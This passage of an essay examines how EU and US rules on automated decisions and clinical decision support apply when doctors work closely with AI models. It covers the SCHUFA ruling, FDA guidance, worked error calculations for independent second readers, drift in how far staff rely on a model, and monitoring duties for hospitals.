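The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, also limits automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

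The leading case on this point concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

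The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

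Such a score is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not explicitly require the human who intervenes to be someone other than the employee who relied on the score.

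The ruling concerns how much the score determines the outcome, regardless of whether the bank's employee could influence the score in return. A loan officer who reads a fixed score fails the feedback criterion for the same reason as the radiologist and the claims official, but the score can legally count as the decision. A doctor who discusses a diagnosis with a chatbot for ten minutes and rejects half of its suggestions may meet the feedback criterion, but the chatbot's output would probably not count as a decision under the ruling.

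It is less clear how the ruling would apply to a sepsis alert. An alert can affect a patient significantly, but clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they do not seem to draw strongly on the alerts. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations, while a hospital that runs its own software may be able to explain the score to the patient. If the ruling did apply, the hospital would face stricter conditions than a bank, because Article 22 further restricts automated decisions based on health data.

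These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. But the digital rights organisation EDRi reported in March 2026 that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*).

### Whether a clinician can review the reasons

In the United States, some decision support software does not count as a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four conditions that Congress set for this:

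1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

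To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. In one of the guidance's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider its suggestions. The program still fails the condition because the developer has not disclosed which parts of the patient's record it uses or which variables influenced the recommendation.

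The FDA also does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review and people over-rely on automation more when they have to act quickly. It lists a sepsis alarm as an example of software that is a device. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted her risk for the next 24 hours.

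"Independently" therefore means only that the clinician must be able to understand the basis of the recommendation and judge it for herself, and she may see the recommendation first. The condition concerns what the developer intends and discloses, so a product does not become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation within two seconds. Software that fails the condition can still be legal, but it remains subject to regulation as a device.

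### Devices that rely on feedback

The FDA already treats feedback as a reason for special attention in one group of products. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that use sensor feedback to automatically adjust or maintain some bodily quantity. Such a device has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the treatment. Examples include automated insulin delivery and a system that adjusts a patient's fluids or drugs according to her measured blood pressure. The latter is essentially the controller Clynes and Kline described in 1960.

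The guidance's diagram of the loop includes the patient. Lenz observes in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that the patient becomes part of the control system, while clinicians may become less involved in responding to changes in her condition. Regulators can therefore treat a person and a device as one loop without deciding whether the person is a cyborg. Their category is narrower than the feedback criterion in some respects, because it requires automatic treatment. Parts of the guidance may apply to pacemakers and brain stimulators, but implants raise further questions, such as what happens over years of use.

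The guidance describes what the FDA expects to see when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device, though it is not binding. Much of it concerns problems that arise only once the parts are connected. A blood pressure sensor may be accurate enough for a bedside monitor but not for a device that changes a drug dose after every reading. A dosing rule that worked when staff applied it hourly in a study may work differently when a machine applies it every minute. Two devices that are each safe on their own may interfere with each other, for instance if one controls the depth of anaesthesia and the other controls blood pressure, since anaesthetics lower blood pressure.

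Manufacturers should therefore find out how much patients differ in their response to treatment, how each patient's response changes over time, and how long the response takes. They should plan for disturbances such as meals and other drugs. They should also describe the device's "fallback mode", the state it enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation.

The guidance also warns that the people who supervise these devices may become passive, trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or lose their skills. It recommends that clinical studies collect data on how users respond in realistic conditions, including when the device has a fault, because the manufacturer can't always predict users' errors.

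A sepsis alert has something like a sensor and an algorithm but no actuator, because the doctor orders the treatment, so the guidance does not apply to it. If we regarded the doctor as the actuator, we could ask similar questions about her, such as how long she takes to respond to an alert, how much doctors differ, and what she does when the software fails during a night shift.

### If the doctor and the model are one unit

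Calling the doctor and the model one system might seem to require a further change in how hospitals oversee them. None of the legal texts contains the following argument, which is an inference:

1. A check on a system is independent only if it comes from outside the system.
2. The doctor and the model form one system.
3. So the doctor's review is not an independent check on that system.
4. A system that can seriously harm patients needs an independent check.
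5. So someone other than the doctor has to check what she and the model decide together.

The doctor could still check the model, as Article 14 envisages, because the model is only one part of the system. But nobody would check the decisions she made with it. For example, if the model repeated her mistaken opinion and she took this as confirmation, she would find it hard to notice the mistake.

Suppose a model judges whether 1,000 scans show cancer and is wrong about 100 of them. A radiologist reviews its answers. On her own, she would be wrong about 20% of scans. If her errors were independent of the model's, she would miss only 20 of its 100 errors. But suppose seeing a wrong answer makes her more likely to agree with it, and she accepts 60 of the 100. If she also accepts all the right answers, 60 of the 1,000 final decisions are wrong.

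A colleague then reads the same scans. In the notation used earlier, *c* is the share of the model's answers that are right and *a*ᵥ is the share of wrong answers that the radiologist accepts. If *b* is the chance that the colleague misses one of the remaining errors, the number left out of *n* scans is

*n*(1 − *c*)*a*ᵥ*b*

If the colleague has not seen the model's answers and is also wrong 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, *b* is 0.2 and 12 errors remain. If he sees the model's answers first and accepts wrong ones as often as the radiologist does, *b* is 0.6 and 36 errors remain. So a second person helps much less if the same software influences both.

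The better check also takes a lot of work. The colleague who has not seen the answers would catch 48 errors but wrongly disagree with about 188 of the 940 correct decisions, so someone would have to settle 236 disagreements. A hospital would probably reserve this procedure for the most serious decisions or for a random sample.

### Testing, drift and staff turnover

If the doctor and the model are one unit, testing the model alone is not enough. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the physicians who could use it, so its score would have been a poor predictor of theirs. A hospital could follow the FDA's approach to closed-loop devices and test its doctors with the model under realistic conditions, including cases where the model is wrong and cases where it stops working.

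The unit can also change while the software stays the same. For example, a team that receives 1,000 recommendations a month might come to trust them more over a year. In this example, rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct one.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20% | 60% |
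| Wrong decisions if the model is right 90% of the time | 65 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | 80 | 136 |

As long as the model is right 90% of the time, the team's results get only slightly worse, because the team also rejects good advice less often. The change becomes dangerous if the model's accuracy falls to 80%, for instance because the hospital starts treating a different group of patients. That fall would have caused 15 more wrong decisions a month in January, but it causes 58 more in December. A hospital that monitored only the model would see the same fall in accuracy in both cases.

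In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic recommend that the system identify missing data and unreliable recommendations during each encounter. They also recommend that the hospital monitor how often staff override the agent, and whether its performance changes over time or differs between groups of patients. They want the results logged and linked to update policies set in advance, because if an agent kept changing itself without oversight, its behaviour would be hard to reproduce and responsibility would be harder to assign. To detect the drift in the example, the hospital would also have to measure how often staff accept wrong advice.

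Staff turnover is another reason to monitor the pair. If newly qualified doctors replace half of a hospital's doctors, the hospital has many new pairs even though the software is the same. The AI Act's test for systems already on the market considers only significant changes in the software's design, so the change in staff would not count.

### The astronaut who denies being ill

If a person and an AI are making bad decisions together without noticing, someone else has to be able to intervene. For the same reason, Clynes and Kline wanted a crewmate or someone on Earth to be able to medicate a psychotic astronaut. The astronaut might carry the drugs in an emergency pump, but people in a psychotic episode often deny that they are ill, so he might refuse to use it. The arrangement would also work only if he was monitored well enough.

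They treated extreme pain differently from psychosis. An astronaut who suffered a terrible accident should be able to choose unconsciousness for himself, because he can tell that he is in pain, whereas psychosis can damage the judgement he would need to recognise it.

A doctor working with a failing model is in a similar position to the psychotic astronaut, though a much milder one. In the trial with heart sounds, most physicians did not report that the AI had got worse, even when researchers asked them directly. A hospital could therefore authorise a safety officer to suspend the software or require a second opinion, even if the doctors using it see no problem. Like the person on Earth, the officer would need good monitoring to know when to act.

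However, the 1960 paper does not support the idea that cyborgs in general need an outside override. Clynes and Kline asked for one in the case of psychosis because the astronaut might be unable to judge his own condition, and that reason would apply equally to an astronaut with no devices in his body. They did not ask for one in their description of the blood pressure controller, although it was a much clearer example of a cyborg.

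Switching off the model may not be enough to make the pair safe. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of unassisted colonoscopies than before. A hospital that suspends its software may have to give doctors more time per patient or call in extra staff, much as a closed-loop device needs a fallback mode.

### Objections to using the label

A doctor may recalculate a dose or reconsider a diagnosis the next morning, and this is useful even though she is checking her own work. She and the model could presumably check their joint decisions in the same way. But people who check their own work tend to miss errors that come from a mistaken belief, because they still hold the belief. This is one reason hospitals have a second nurse check the dose of certain dangerous drugs. The doctor's own review can still be useful, since the argument requires only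 that she not be the sole independent check.

A more serious problem is that its first premise is false. Whether a check is independent depends on whether it is likely to fail in the same cases and for the same reasons as the system it checks, not on whether it lies outside that system. Cars have two brake circuits so that one still works if the other leaks, and the circuits are fairly independent even though they belong to the same car. Two separate models may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on the same data.

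The conclusion can still be right, but it needs evidence that the doctor's errors depend on the model's. Such evidence exists even where there is no feedback loop. In the eye-tracking study, readers were much worse with the software than without it at detecting the cancers it missed. They could not change the software's output, so they would fail the feedback criterion. A law that required an independent second reader only for cyborgs would exclude these readers, who clearly needed one.

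The label could also give people an excuse. A company might argue that a human–AI unit is partly human, so its decisions are never "solely" automated and Article 22 never applies. This would reopen the gap the CJEU wanted to close in the SCHUFA case. A developer might refuse to publish its model's accuracy, arguing that only the pair's results matter. A hospital might give doctors less time for review because their review was no longer "independent". Yet in the 1,000-scan example, the radiologist still caught 40 of the model's errors even though the model influenced her.

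The classification could also cause a problem under the FDA's fourth condition for exemption, which requires that a doctor be able to review the software's recommendations independently. If being one unit with a model meant that she could not do this, no software that formed such a unit could be exempt. A chatbot that explained its sources and answered her objections would then face stricter rules than one that gave a single answer and did not respond to her reply, even though these features might make its errors easier to find.

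The label may still be a useful reminder to study the doctor and the model together. But the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices already recommends studying users and devices together in realistic conditions, because of known hazards such as complacency and loss of skill.

### One hospital under both descriptions

Suppose a private hospital in the EU buys a language model that its doctors use to discuss diagnoses. The product is a high-risk medical device, and the AI Act's rules already apply to it. The middle column lists duties based on Articles 14 and 26. The last column adds what would seem to follow if each doctor and the model were treated as one unit.

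| Task | Doctor and model as separate | Additional duty if they are one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for use | Follow the instructions and check any input data the hospital controls | Test doctors with the model, including on cases where it is wrong |
| Assigning oversight | Choose competent and trained people, who may be the doctors using the model | Include someone who does not use the model for the same cases |
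| Checking decisions | Make sure the overseer can reject or override the model's output | Have a colleague assess some cases without seeing the output |
| Monitoring | Monitor the model and keep its logs for at least six months | Measure how often doctors accept right and wrong advice |
| Stopping | Suspend use if the model appears to present a risk | Let an outside person intervene when the pair performs badly, even if the model has not changed |
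| Working without the model | No specific duty in these two articles | Make sure doctors can still diagnose safely without it |
| Responding to change | Follow any new instructions from the developer | Test again after major changes in staff or in how much they rely on the model |
| Reporting incidents | Inform the developer and the authorities | Include what the doctor and the model told each other |

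Every duty in the last column also makes sense if the doctor and the model are separate, provided there is evidence that doctors rely on the model too much or lose skill by using it. The hospital could adopt all of them without deciding which description is correct. It would do better to set the amount of checking by measuring overreliance and considering how serious an error would be.

A hospital that checks too few cases may miss a rise in errors. Suppose doctors discuss 10,000 cases a year with the model, the hospital has a colleague assess 200 of them without seeing the output, and later test results show which diagnoses were right. If the pairs' error rate rises from 8% one year to 12% the next, the hospital would expect to find about 16 errors in the first year and 24 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have to check about 900 cases each year to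 have an 80% chance of detecting the change.
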